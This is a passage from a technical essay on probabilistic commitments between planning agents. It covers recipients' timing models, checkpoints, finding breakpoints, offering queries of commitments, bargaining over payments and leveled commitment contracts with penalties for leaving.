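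They then repeated the experiment with random pairs of provider and recipient, but reversed the provider's incentives. The provider now had a reason to shut the gate early, because it lost up to 1 at every step while the gate was open and nothing once it had shut the gate for good. In the settings with a fourth action, that action could now shut the gate quickly. As before, the first four columns are for the promise with the highest joint value, and each loss is a percentage of V_on − V_off.

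| Recipient's model | No fourth action | Success near 0 | Success near 0.5 | Success near 0.9 | Range over all twelve cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal enablement | 4.00% | 0.68% | 3.08% | 0.71% | 0.01–22.66% |
| Maximal enablement | 11.04% | 8.12% | 45.09% | 50.00% | 4.80–50.00% |
| Constant change | 7.56% | 2.56% | 2.48% | 0.45% | 0.01–9.47% |
| Minimal value timing | 10.82% | 6.62% | 2.81% | 0.52% | 0.45–15.02% |
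| Minimax regret timing | 7.24% | 7.56% | 4.72% | 5.62% | 4.45–22.99% |

No model does nearly as well here as minimal enablement did for achievement commitments, where its average loss never exceeded 0.40%. Its worst loss here, 22.66%, occurs with the promise that suits the provider best, when the fourth action works about half the time. This is probably the same failure as in the first counterexample. A provider that has promised little tries to shut the gate at once. If the first attempt fails, the recipient sees an open gate at time 1 and expects it to stay open until T, but the provider tries again.

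Maximal enablement had the lowest average loss in the first test but the highest in most cases of the second. In the first test, the gate was as likely to shut late as early. In the second, the providers wanted to shut it early, which is bad for a recipient that expects it to shut as late as possible.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, constant change had the lowest loss, or tied for it, in eight of the twelve cases, and was never more than about 3.6 percentage points behind the best model. They conclude that no model is reliable, which is fair if the standard is a loss below 1%. But for the promises that suited the recipient best, the loss from assuming constant change was at most 0.02% in any setting. These promises tend to have a late deadline and a small chance of the gate closing, so spreading that chance over many steps is a reasonable guess. A recipient that has to guess, and cares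 about its average result more than its worst case, should probably assume constant change. It should be less confident if it knows that its provider would like to shut the gate at a particular moment.

### Adding a checkpoint

The provider could also promise more. In the first counterexample, it could add that the gate will certainly be open until time 3. The recipient would then know that it can get through, because it only needs the gate to be open at time 2, when it takes its third step. It would walk straight left for a total cost of 3 and lose nothing. The provider was going to keep the gate open until time 4 anyway, so the extra promise doesn't restrict it here.

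A promise about an intermediate time leaves the recipient with less to guess about the times before and after it. Among the 2,002 lists in which the gate is open at time 6 with probability 0.1, only 315 also have it open at time 3 with probability 0.6.

Zhang et al. tested this on 12 influences, using the provider that moves around a ring of four cells. Telling the recipient the probabilities for time 1 and for halfway to the deadline greatly reduced its losses for maintenance commitments, though it had made little difference for achievement commitments. It was the only approach that reliably helped with maintenance across the deadlines and probabilities they tried.

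The test measures how much the recipient gains from the additional probabilities, but not what the provider loses by having to stick to them. A small example can show both. Suppose the provider earns 1 for each time step from 1 to 10 at which the gate is shut, and can shut it at any time. If it promises only that the gate will be open at time 4 with probability 0.5, its best policy is to toss a coin at the start, then shut the gate at time 1 if it lands heads and at time 5 if it lands tails.

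| Promise | Provider's value | Recipient's value | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at time 4 with probability 0.5 | 8 | −5.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, and certainly open until time 3 | 6.5 | −3 | 3.5 |
| The same, but with the checkpoint at time 2 | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| Certainly open until time 2, with no later promise | 8 | −3 | 5 |

With a checkpoint at time 3, the provider loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 2.5, so the checkpoint is worthwhile for a cooperative pair. If the provider earned 2 per step, it would lose 3 and the checkpoint would no longer be worthwhile. With a checkpoint at time 2, when the recipient needs the gate, the recipient gains just as much and the provider loses less.

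The last promise in the table is the best, and it has only one time and one probability. When the recipient will use the gate once and both agents know when, they may not need more detail as long as they choose the right deadline. Checkpoints are more useful when the recipient's moves can fail, or when it needs the gate more than once, because then no single deadline fits.

Each checkpoint adds one inequality to the provider's linear program and limits how the provider can change its plans later. Under the safe rule, a new plan must preserve the old plan's chance of success at every checkpoint still ahead. A rover that expects to learn a lot during its journey should therefore be more reluctant to agree to checkpoints than a robot with a fixed routine. Zhang and colleagues leave open how many time steps, and which ones, a commitment should specify to keep the recipient's loss below a given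 level.

### Promising to restore the condition

People who promise to maintain something often mean that they will repair it if it fails. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2021) includes this duty in its formal definition of a maintenance commitment. Such a commitment has five parts: a debtor, a creditor, a condition that activates it, a condition to maintain, and a condition that ends it. For example, an engine manufacturer commits to an airline to keep an engine running until their contract expires.

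Earlier logical accounts reduced such a promise to an achievement commitment whose result is "always p". Telang and colleagues object that this doesn't fit a gardener who promises a green lawn. If the lawn turns brown for a week, "always green" becomes permanently false, but the gardener can still restore the lawn, and most people would expect him to.

Their commitment therefore has a separate state for a condition that has lapsed. When the engine stops, the commitment moves into this state, and the manufacturer adopts the goal of getting the engine running again. Once the engine is running, the commitment becomes active again. The manufacturer violates the commitment only if the engine has stopped and the manufacturer believes it won't be able to get the engine running again. An agent may also look ahead and act before the condition fails. Telang and colleagues prove that a commitment does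 not stay in the lapsed state forever if agents act on all their goals and do not cycle endlessly between states.

This kind of promise could help the recipient at the gate only if it has a time limit. Suppose the provider promises to reopen the gate within three steps if it shuts, and then to leave it open. A recipient that walks straight left reaches location 1 at time 2 and waits there until time 5 at the latest. The trip takes at most 6 steps, so walking left is never worse than walking right. A promise to reopen the gate "eventually" would not help, because the recipient could still be waiting when its time ran out. Telang and colleagues leave explicit times in commitments to future work.

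The probabilistic approach has the opposite gap. Zhang and colleagues let the gate change only once, so a provider that shuts it by accident cannot reopen it. They note that agents could represent a longer history as a series of alternating maintenance and achievement commitments. The engine contract would then become a promise to keep the engine running, followed by a promise to have it running again by some time with some probability, and so on. An airline could plan its flights around those times and probabilities.

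### Sending the whole influence

With a checkpoint at every time step, the recipient knows the provider's complete influence and no longer has to guess. Witwicki and Durfee plan with complete influences, searching over them instead of over policies. To find which probabilities a provider can achieve, they use a linear program with some whole-number variables to look for a deterministic policy that achieves a probability between 0 and 1. The probability they find divides that range in two, and they search each part in the same way until the remaining gaps are small enough.

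The probabilities don't have to be exact. On the four-agent problems, rounding them to within 0.1 lost only 1% of the team's reward. Rounding to within 0.2 lost nearly 8%, which was more than a third of the benefit of coordination. A provider could probably state its influence to one decimal place without much harm, at least in problems like these.

A list with one probability per time step is enough for a gate that changes only once and is affected only by the provider, but other influences need more detail. Witwicki and Durfee describe a satellite that needs clear skies to photograph a rover's route. If the morning is cloudy, the satellite is less likely to have a path ready by the afternoon, so a rover that watches the weather can make a better forecast than one with a fixed list. One agent may also have two effects that depend on each other. If planning one path leaves a satellite too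 little time for another, a rover that needs both cannot multiply the two probabilities to find the chance of getting both.

Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, work out what an influence must contain in general. In their example, a waiter may need to know only how long the cook will take to prepare the food. In their method, influence-based abstraction, an agent computes the probabilities of the outside events that directly affect it, given the relevant part of its own history. It then adds these probabilities to a small model of its own surroundings. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the agent's best plan in the small model is also its best plan in the full one, as long as the other agents' policies are fixed. The result also covers agents with competing goals and agents that see only part of their surroundings.

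The agent may have to remember a lot to do this. Congeduti and colleagues describe a traffic light whose departing cars may drive around the network and return, so it has to remember how many cars it has sent out to predict how many will arrive. The number of possible histories usually grows exponentially with time. Even an agent that remembers one yes-or-no observation per step has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* (2026), which covers models of this kind, also treats exact influence as intractable in practice, because an agent would have to list every source of influence and keep updating its estimates.

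Requiring policies to be fixed still allows agents to learn, as Congeduti and colleagues point out, because a policy can depend on everything an agent has seen. A provider that re-plans by a known method therefore has a definite influence, even if it doesn't yet know which plan it will end up with. It could estimate that influence by simulating its own learning and re-planning many times, then send the recipient the resulting frequencies. These would be only a forecast unless the provider also committed to them.

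If the provider sends nothing, the recipient can try to learn the influence from experience. The general bound on the loss, 2 × h² × R × E, applies to maintenance as well as achievement, since it depends only on the size E of the largest error. Congeduti and colleagues also express the bound in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training a neural network to predict events usually reduces the average of this divergence, which tends to help, but the bound depends on the worst history.

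It also lets two agents that predict each other check whether their plans fit together. If each agent's plan is the best reply to the influence it predicts, and no prediction is off by more than E, neither agent can gain more than 2 × h² × R × E by changing its plan alone.

The bound requires too much data to be useful to a recipient at the gate. With ten steps and a penalty of 1 per step, E must be 0.005 or less to guarantee a loss of at most 1. Using the kind of sampling estimate in Congeduti and colleagues' work, the recipient would need about 480,000 observations of the still-open gate at each time step to be 95% sure of that accuracy. The average prediction error on test data, which tracked the agents' losses in Congeduti and colleagues' experiments, is a much more practical guide.

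## Which commitment gives two cooperating agents the most together

So far the recipient has had to make the best of a promise whose time and probability were already fixed. A cooperative pair also has to choose them. It wants the highest joint value among the promises that the provider can keep:

maximise vᵖ(T, p) + vʳ(T, p), for T from 1 to the horizon and p no higher than the provider can achieve at T

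The provider's value, vᵖ(T, p), comes from its best policy that keeps the promise. The recipient's value, vʳ(T, p), comes from its best plan given how it models the promise, so vʳ is a forecast. In their work on querying, Zhang and colleagues use minimal enablement for this forecast, so the recipient expects the gate to open at time T with probability p and otherwise never to open.

The pair can't test every promise, because the probability p can take any value. They could test a grid of probabilities instead, but a coarse grid may miss the best promise, and a fine one takes a lot of computation because both agents must solve a planning problem for each test.

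### How strong a promise can be

To find the highest probability it can promise for a time T, the provider temporarily replaces its reward with one that is 1 if the gate is open at time T and 0 otherwise, then solves its MDP. The expected total of this reward is the probability that the gate is open at time T, so the optimal value is the highest probability the provider can promise. It can also promise any lower probability, because p is only a minimum.

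The robot whose switch works 70% of the time can open the gate by times 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.7, 0.91, 0.973 and 0.992. The next table compares the strongest promise for each time, assuming that each try carries a penalty of 1 and the recipient starts at location 3.

| Promise | Robot's value | Recipient's forecast | Forecast joint value | Actual joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
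| T = 1, p = 0.7 | −1 | −4.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| T = 2, p = 0.91 | −1.3 | −3.63 | −4.93 | −4.93 |
| T = 3, p = 0.973 | −1.39 | −4.16 | −5.55 | −4.64 |
| T = 4, p = 0.992 | −1.42 | −5.04 | −6.46 | −4.57 |

According to the forecasts, the pair should choose time 2, when the recipient reaches the gate. With time 1, the robot has only one try. With time 3 or 4, the recipient expects to wait beside a shut gate.

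The last column shows what the agents would actually earn. To keep the promise for time 4, the robot must start trying immediately, so the gate is already open at time 2 with probability 0.91. The recipient usually walks straight through, and the later tries only help if the first two fail. The promise for time 4 is the best in the table, but the pair would reject it because it is forecast to earn less than making no promise.

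The pair loses about 0.36 here because the recipient's guess about timing affects the choice of promise as well as the plan it makes afterwards. A checkpoint would correct the mistake. If the robot adds that the gate will be open at time 2 with probability 0.91, the forecast joint value of the last promise rises to −4.64, and the pair chooses it. Even without it, under the conditions that make minimal enablement safe, the recipient earns at least its forecast on average, so the pair gets at least the joint value it agreed on.

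### Why only a few probabilities matter

For a fixed T, a higher p never helps the provider, because it leaves fewer policies to choose from. The provider's value also falls faster as p rises. Suppose it earns 10 with no promise and 8.8 with a promise of 0.6. If it chooses between those two policies by tossing a coin, it delivers with probability 0.3 and earns 9.4 on average. Its best policy for a promise of 0.3 must earn at least that much. So the curve of the provider's value is never below a straight line between two of its points, which makes it concave. Zhang and colleagues prove this by averaging the occupancy measures of the two policies. The average satisfies the same linear constraints, so it describes a single policy that does as well as the coin toss.

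The curve is made of straight pieces because the provider has finitely many deterministic policies. Each has a probability of delivery and an expected reward, and the provider can reach any point between them by mixing policies. The curve is the upper edge of all these points, so it bends only at deterministic policies. Most deterministic policies lie below the edge. For example, a policy that delivers with probability 0.5 and earns 8.5 is useless to this provider, because a mixture of the other two delivers equally often and earns 9.

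If the provider's favourite policy already opens the gate some of the time, the curve is flat up to that probability. A cooperative provider should promise at least that probability, since it loses nothing by doing so.

The published proof describes the provider's value as the largest of a set of linear functions of p. By itself, this would make the curve convex, the opposite of what the theorem claims. The theorem is still correct, because each of these functions applies only over a limited range of p.

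The recipient's curve really is the largest of a set of linear functions. With minimal enablement, the value of any one plan is

p × (its value if the gate opens at T) + (1 − p) × (its value if the gate never opens)

This is a straight line in p. The recipient picks the plan with the highest line, so its value is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is convex. At location 3, with T = 2, the two lines that matter are −6 for going right and 7p − 10 for going left. The recipient's value is flat up to p = 4/7 and then rises with slope 7. The value never falls as p increases if an open gate is at least as good for the recipient as a shut one. The curve would also be convex under maximal enablement or constant change, because the chance of each opening time is a fixed share of p in those models too.

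Between two bends in the provider's curve, the provider's value is a straight line and the recipient's is convex, so their sum is convex and is highest at one end of the interval. So for each T the best p is 0, the highest feasible probability, or a point where the provider's slope changes. Zhang and colleagues call these points the provider's breakpoints. Points where the recipient's slope changes are never better than the points around them, because the slope of the joint value can only increase there.

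The list of candidates depends on the provider's problem alone, so the provider can work it out before it knows anything about the recipient.

The provider still has to repeat this for every T. The provider prefers a later deadline than the recipient does, and the theorems don't establish the shape of the sum as T changes.

### A middling promise can be worse than none

Suppose that for some T the provider can promise at most p = 0.9, and that its value is 10 with no promise, 8.8 at p = 0.6 and 7 at p = 0.9, and changes linearly between these points. The recipient ignores the gate until p reaches 0.5, so it gains nothing from a weaker promise. Above 0.5, it gains 1 for each 0.1 increase in p.

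| Promised p | Provider's value | Recipient's gain | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 8.8 | 1 | 9.8 |
| 0.65 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The provider's breakpoints are 0, 0.6 and 0.9, so the pair needs to compare only three joint values, which are 10, 9.8 and 11 respectively. Promising 0.9 is best, and promising 0.6 is worse than promising nothing. The worst choice is 0.5, because the provider gives up 1 and the recipient still walks the other way.

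Two agents who compromised between a weak promise and a strong one would therefore do badly here, but a compromise is sometimes right. Suppose the recipient needs less assurance and benefits less from it, gaining nothing up to p = 0.2 and then 0.5 for every further 0.1 of p. The joint values at the three breakpoints are now 10, 10.8 and 10.5, so the pair should choose p = 0.6.

### Finding the breakpoints

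Zhang and colleagues find the breakpoints with a binary search. For each T, the provider does the following:

1. It computes the highest feasible probability and its own value at both ends of the interval from 0 to that probability.
2. It computes its value at the midpoint.
3. If this equals the average of the values at the two ends, the curve is straight over the whole interval, and the provider stops there.
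4. If it is higher, the curve bends somewhere inside. The provider splits the interval in half and repeats the test on each half.

One midpoint is enough because a concave curve that touches the straight line between its ends must follow that line all the way.

In the worked example, the interval runs from 0 to 0.9, and the provider's values at the two ends are 10 and 7. The value at the midpoint, 0.45, is 9.1 rather than the average of 8.5, so the search splits the interval there. The curve is straight from 0 to 0.45 but bends at 0.6. Further halving gets closer to the bend but never reaches it, because 0.6 is two thirds of 0.9 and halving produces only halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Zhang and colleagues present the search as a way to find the exact optimum, but their published procedure would never end here. A working version needs a minimum width at which to stop splitting. After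 ten halvings, the interval that contains the bend is less than 0.001 wide, which is close enough for almost any purpose.

The provider could find the bend exactly by adding a bonus for an open gate at time T and solving its ordinary MDP. The bonus is 10/3, because the straight line from 10 to 7 falls by that much for each unit of probability. With the bonus, the policies for no promise and for 0.9 are both worth 10, but the policy for 0.6 is worth 8.8 + 2 = 10.8, so the solver returns that one. If no policy were worth more than 10, the line would have no bend.

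Once the provider has the candidates for every T, a central planner that knows both agents' problems can compute both agents' values for each candidate and choose the one with the highest sum.

### Search by trial and adjustment

Earlier methods searched for good commitments without using breakpoints. In *Commitment-driven distributed joint policy search*, Witwicki and Durfee (2007) wrote commitments as constraints in each agent's linear program and added a heuristic search over the commitments. The search starts with a set of commitments and locally adjusts their times and probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the first search algorithm for probabilistic commitments.

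*Commitment-based service coordination* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2009) turned the search into a protocol. An agent requests a service, another agent replies with a time and a probability, and they continue until they agree on when and how to work together. In tests, the protocol produced approximately optimal policies in a small fraction of the time an optimal method needed.

Witwicki's *Commitment Abstraction for Efficient Planning and Coordination in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* summarises the search as a loop. The agents select a set of commitments, compute policies that keep them, estimate the quality of the joint result, and repeat until no adjustment improves it. The linear program also shows whether an agent can keep a proposed set of commitments.

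This approach doesn't guarantee a good result. In the worked example, if the pair starts with no promise and tries p = 0.1, the joint value falls from 10 to 9.8. It keeps falling until p = 0.5, so a search that accepts only improvements would stay at no promise and never find the joint value of 11 at p = 0.9. Starting from several commitments would reduce this risk. In their later work on influences, Witwicki and Durfee acknowledge that the 2007 method had no formal guarantees.

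The constraints improved on older methods, which used artificial rewards and penalties to push an agent towards its commitments. In the worked example, a bonus for opening the gate leads the provider to ignore the gate if the bonus is below 2, to open it with probability 0.6 if the bonus is between 2 and 6, and to open it with probability 0.9 if the bonus is above 6. No bonus reliably produces 0.7. With a constraint, the provider can promise 0.7 and keep to it exactly. This matters less when agents are looking for the single best commitment, which is always at a breakpoint, than when they have to keep a promise they chose for other reasons.

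### Offering a choice

Usually neither agent knows the other's problem. The provider knows its own breakpoints but not what the gate is worth to the recipient. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the provider sends the recipient a query, a short list of k commitments, each marked with the provider's own value for it. The recipient computes its own value for each commitment, adds the provider's value, and picks the commitment with the highest sum. The provider writes the query because only it knows which promises it can keep.

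A short list reduces communication and also the recipient's computation, because the recipient has to solve one planning problem for each offer. The two agents reveal very little about themselves. The provider sends a time, a probability and a value for each of the k offers, and the recipient replies with the number of the offer it chooses. The method relies on the provider to report these figures honestly, and cooperative agents have no reason to distort them.

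To choose its offers, the provider needs some idea of who might be answering. It has a list of possible recipients, each with a probability. The expected utility of selection (EUS) of a query Q is the joint value that the pair can expect once the recipient has chosen:

EUS(Q) = average, over the possible recipients, of the highest vᵖ(c) + vʳ(c) among the commitments c in Q

Suppose the provider in the worked example faces one of three equally likely recipients. The demanding one gains nothing until p exceeds 0.5, the easygoing one starts to gain at p = 0.2, and the indifferent one never uses the gate.

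| Recipient | No promise | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 10 | 9.8 | 11 |
| Easygoing | 10 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Indifferent | 10 | 8.8 | 7 |
| Average | 10 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

If the provider had to decide alone, it would promise nothing, and the average would be 10. If it offers a choice between no promise and 0.9, the indifferent recipient takes no promise and the other two take 0.9. The EUS is then (11 + 10.5 + 10) / 3 = 10.5. With all three offers, the EUS is 10.6.

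The provider still only needs to consider its breakpoints when it offers a choice of commitments. Each offer in a query serves the recipients who would pick it, so the provider can replace the offer with the best single commitment for that group without lowering the EUS. This commitment is also at one of the breakpoints, because the average of convex curves is convex.

### Choosing the offers one at a time

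A provider with 200 candidate commitments can form 19,900 pairs and about 2.5 billion lists of five. It can avoid evaluating most of these by choosing greedily. It starts with the best single commitment, then repeatedly adds whichever one raises the EUS most. Choosing five this way takes 990 comparisons.

Greedy choice works well here because EUS is submodular, meaning an extra offer adds less to a longer list than to a shorter one contained in it. In the example, adding 0.6 to a list with only "no promise" raises the EUS by 0.27, since the easygoing recipient would take it. If the list already includes 0.9, adding 0.6 raises the EUS by only 0.1, because 0.9 already serves the easygoing recipient fairly well.

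For submodular functions, a theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) guarantees that the greedy list achieves at least

1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ

of the value of the best list with k offers. This is 75% for two offers and 67% for five, and it approaches 63% for long lists.

Greedy choice can pick a worse set of promises when the best single promise is a compromise. Suppose a provider faces one of two equally likely recipients. The first gains 10 from an early promise and nothing from a late one, and the second gains 10 from the late promise and nothing from the early one. Both gain 6 from a promise in between. The greedy provider offers the compromise first and then adds one of the other two, for an average gain of 8. Offering the early and late promises would give an average gain of 10.

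The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the total value, not to the gain from coordinating. In the example with three recipients, the best pair of offers has an EUS of 10.5. The guaranteed value is only 75% of this, or about 7.9, but the agents already get 10 with no promise. Many rewards in these problems are also negative, and a percentage of a negative total means little. The provider can fix both problems by always letting the recipient choose "no promise" and measuring each list of offers by how much it adds to the value with no promise. This gain is zero when there are no further offers, never negative, and submodular, so the same theorem guarantees at least 75% of the most that two further offers could add.

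### How well queries work

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 50 random problems and 50 versions of the Overcooked kitchen. The random problems were of the kind they used to compare recipients' models, and each had ten possible recipients. They compared the breakpoints with evenly spaced grids and with the probabilities that deterministic policies can reach, which Witwicki and Durfee had used. The table shows the average number of candidates for each commitment time. The grids have fewer points than their spacing suggests because the provider leaves out promises it cannot keep.

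| Candidates | Random problems | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with steps of 0.1 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Grid with steps of 0.05 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| Grid with steps of 0.02 | 37.1 | 28.0 |
| Deterministic policies, merged within 0.02 | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Breakpoints | 10.0 | 4.9 |

In the random problems, the breakpoints gave the highest EUS, and only the finest grid came close. With 20 possible times and ten possible recipients, that grid requires about 7,400 recipient plans, while the breakpoints require 2,000. The reduction is larger in the kitchen, probably because most of the chef's actions have predictable results.

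The greedy lists did nearly as well as the best lists found by exhaustive search, and far better than their guaranteed minimum. This also held when the provider considered some recipients much more likely than others, and when it had to allow for 50 possible recipients.

In the kitchen, the chef loses 1 for every step the pot boils. The waiter earns between 5 and 15 for the delivery but loses a little for each step away from its customer. The chef knows how likely the pot is to boil but not how much the waiter earns or loses, so it can't tell how urgent the tomato is.

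On the scale where no promise scores 0 and the central planner scores 100, the best possible commitment, chosen by a planner with full information about both halves, scored 99.9. Two offers scored 99.6, and a random commitment scored 14.5. So the pair lost only 0.1 points by coordinating through a single promise, and another 0.3 by limiting the chef to two offers. These scores come from the policies the agents followed, so they include any loss from the waiter's guess about timing.

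The results look weaker on the random problems, where the best commitment earned 0.90 of the central planner's value and a random commitment earned 0.82. These figures can't be compared directly with the kitchen's, because they are shares of the total reward and not of the gain from coordinating. If the agents would have earned 0.80 with no promise, for instance, the best commitment achieved only half of the possible gain. Zhang and colleagues call the loss modest, but they do not report that baseline.

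The recipient's guess about timing probably explains little of the missing 0.10. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of recipients' models on similar problems, recipients with minimal enablement lost, when the promise had the highest joint value, an average of 0.27% of what the gate was worth. A central planner has the further advantage of seeing the provider's state at every step, so it can send the recipient left when the provider is about to open the gate and right when it is not. The chef's work follows a fairly fixed sequence, so the waiter has less to gain from watching it. A single promise is therefore likely to work best when the provider's progress is predictable.

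The contrast between 0.82 and 14.5 also suggests that random promises are nearly worthless only in some problems. The waiter in the kitchen can deliver nothing without the chef, but the recipient in the gate problems can always walk the other way, so a badly chosen promise often makes little difference to it.

### More rounds and more promises

The method settles on one promise after one query, but a second query could improve the result. In the example with three recipients, the provider could first offer a choice between no promise and 0.9. If the recipient picks 0.9, the provider knows that the recipient is not the indifferent one and can then offer a choice between 0.6 and 0.9. The pair reaches 10.6 on average, with no more than two offers at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested the second step of a two-query exchange and found that greedy lists still worked well after the provider had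 updated its beliefs. They leave open how to choose the first list when a second will follow.

Another experiment used a kitchen with three dishes, in which the chef's promise names one dish as well as a time and a probability. Because the chef still makes only one promise, it can find the breakpoints for each dish separately. The results were almost the same as before, at 99.6 for two offers and 99.9 for five.

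Choosing several promises at once is harder because they compete for the provider's time. A robot with two steps and two switches can promise a probability of 0.91 for one gate or 0.7 for each of the two, but not 0.91 for each. If the gates serve two different recipients, the argument about breakpoints still holds. The provider's value becomes a surface made of flat pieces, and the best pair of probabilities is at a corner of one of them, though there may be many more corners than breakpoints. If a single recipient needs both gates, the argument fails because the recipient's value depends on whether the gates open together. Two promises of 0.5 could mean that both gates open together half of the time, or that exactly one of them always opens.

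The argument also fails for chains of promises. If one agent opens a gate for a second, which then delivers a part to a third, the second agent is both recipient and provider. Which policies keep the second agent's promise depends on how likely the gate is to open, so that agent's value need not be convex in the promise it receives. The third agent should also revise its forecast once it is clear that the gate has stayed shut. Witwicki suggests handling this with a policy over commitments, which would specify how the agents revise later promises when an earlier one fails.

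Some agents depend on each other. Witwicki, Oliehoek and Kaelbling (2012), in *Heuristic Search of Multiagent Influence Space*, consider two robots that search a house for a target. Moving uses energy, and the robots stop losing reward as soon as either finds the target, so each robot's best route depends on how likely the other is to have found it by each time step. Their method builds up both robots' influences one time step at a time. For each partial set of influences, it estimates the most reward the team could still achieve, and it discards the set if it has already found a complete solution with a higher reward than that estimate. The estimates are never too low, so the search cannot discard the best solution.

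The search was much faster than trying every influence, especially on problems where trying them all took a long time. But the number of influences can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Zhang and colleagues' method needs far less computation because it handles only one promise in one direction. They leave chains and cycles of commitments to future work.

In the more recent *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), each agent proposes a plan of its own future actions, and the agents then decide whether to commit to these proposals. They learn both steps by gradually adjusting their policies towards higher reward. The length of a commitment grows only in proportion to the planning horizon, and an agent doesn't have to disclose what it would do in other states. These commitments specify actions, whereas a probabilistic commitment specifies a result and leaves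 the actions to the provider. The method drops the assumption that the agents want to maximise the same sum, so it must give each agent its own reason to commit.

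## Which commitments agents accept when their interests differ

The cooperative pair in the example with breakpoints at 0, 0.6 and 0.9 chose the strongest promise because it reduced the provider's reward by 3 and raised the recipient's by 4. A provider that cares only about its own reward would refuse that promise and any weaker one that reduced its reward, however much the recipient needed the gate. Without compensation, it will promise no more than the policy that maximises its own reward already delivers.

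If the recipient can pay the provider an amount t for the promise, the provider gains t − 3 and the recipient gains 4 − t, so any payment between 3 and 4 leaves both better off. The payment cancels out when their gains are added, so the pair still wants the promise with the highest joint value and disagrees only about the price. No price would work for the promise of 0.6, because the provider would lose 1.2 and this recipient would gain only 1.

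### Splitting the gain

Bargaining theory has several ways to pick a payment t between 3 and 4. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains, (t − 3)(4 − t), which gives a payment of 3.5. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, the agents take turns making offers, and the total gain shrinks with each round of delay. If it shrinks by 10% a round, the agent that makes the first offer gets 1/1.9 of the gain, or about 53%, so a provider that goes first would receive about 3.53. If one agent can make a single final offer, it gets nearly all of the gain.

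Without such assumptions, almost any price can be stable. If the provider will accept nothing below 3.9, the recipient's best reply is to pay 3.9. An agent can therefore benefit from a reputation for stubbornness, but two stubborn agents with incompatible demands get no deal. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that the ability to commit can evolve just because it wins an agent a larger share of a fixed total, and that even commitments that hurt the common good can evolve.

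The agents may also have reason to lie. The query method for cooperative pairs relies on honest figures from the provider. A provider that expects to split the gain would rather say that it loses 3.8 by making the promise. If the recipient says that the promise is worth only 3.3, they miss a deal that would have gained them 1 together. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* cites a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite that describes settings where no procedure can both give the agents a reason to be honest and always reach the efficient outcome.

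### Paying to leave

The price of a promise depends on the provider's other options, which can change after the agents have agreed. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose contracts that either agent may leave by paying the other a penalty. A leveled commitment contract specifies what each agent must do, a price, and a penalty for each agent. A very high penalty makes the contract binding, while a penalty of zero leaves the agent free to leave.

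Suppose a contract is worth 4 to the provider and 3 to the recipient, including any payment between them. After signing, the provider receives an outside offer, which is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10. The provider can't both take the offer and keep the contract. If it leaves, the recipient gets only the penalty.

With a penalty of 3, the provider leaves if the offer minus 3 is more than 4, so the offer must exceed 7. The contract is worth 7 to the pair, so the provider leaves exactly when doing so raises the joint value. This happens 30% of the time and raises the joint value by 1.5 on average, so the right to leave adds 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 to the expected joint value.

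| Penalty | Provider leaves if the offer exceeds | Change in provider's value | Change in recipient's value | Change in joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +1.80 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.25 | −1.00 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| 5 | 9 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| 6 or more | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best penalty for breaking a commitment equals what the recipient loses, because the provider then benefits from breaking it only when its gain exceeds that loss. Lawyers call breaking a commitment in that case an efficient breach. *Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* (2013) describes how one can arise when an accident, such as a strike, makes performance more expensive, or when a seller finds a buyer who values the goods more. It recommends that software agents settle penalties in advance, since otherwise they cannot work out when to keep a commitment.

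The provider wouldn't sign at these terms, because the average outside offer is 5 and the contract is worth only 4.45 to it, even with the right to leave. The recipient can solve this by paying 1 more, which makes completing the contract worth 5 to the provider and 2 to the recipient. The best penalty then falls to 2, and the provider still leaves when the outside offer exceeds 7. The provider now expects 5.45 from the contract, whereas a binding contract at the same price would give it 5, the same as it could expect by waiting for an outside offer.

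The penalty has to change with the price. If it had stayed at 3, the provider would have left only for offers above 8, and the gain would have fallen from 0.45 to 0.40. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) shows that agents can divide the gain in any proportion without reducing it, as long as both benefit.

The agents could instead list the events that would release the provider, but such lists are hard to complete and to verify. Sandholm and Lesser add that the number of combinations of events grows quickly, and that an agent may lie about an event that only it can see. With a penalty, nobody has to verify the outside offer, because the provider shows that the offer is good enough by paying the penalty to take it.

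The right penalty can also change over time. Suppose the recipient is at location 3 and the provider has promised that the gate will certainly be open at time 2. If the provider withdraws, the penalty that covers the recipient's loss is 3 before the recipient's first step, 5 after one step and 7 after two, because the recipient must retrace each step it has taken towards the gate. Sandholm and Lesser allow for penalties that rise with time, although they analyse fixed ones. They also prove that a right to leave may not improve on a binding contract if one party has little to fall back on and gives up its alternatives before the other decides whether to leave.

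### Waiting for the other side to leave

When both agents have outside offers, each has a reason to stay committed a little longer than it would like, because if the other leaves first, the one that stayed is also free and collects a penalty instead of paying one. Sandholm and Lesser call this strategic breach.

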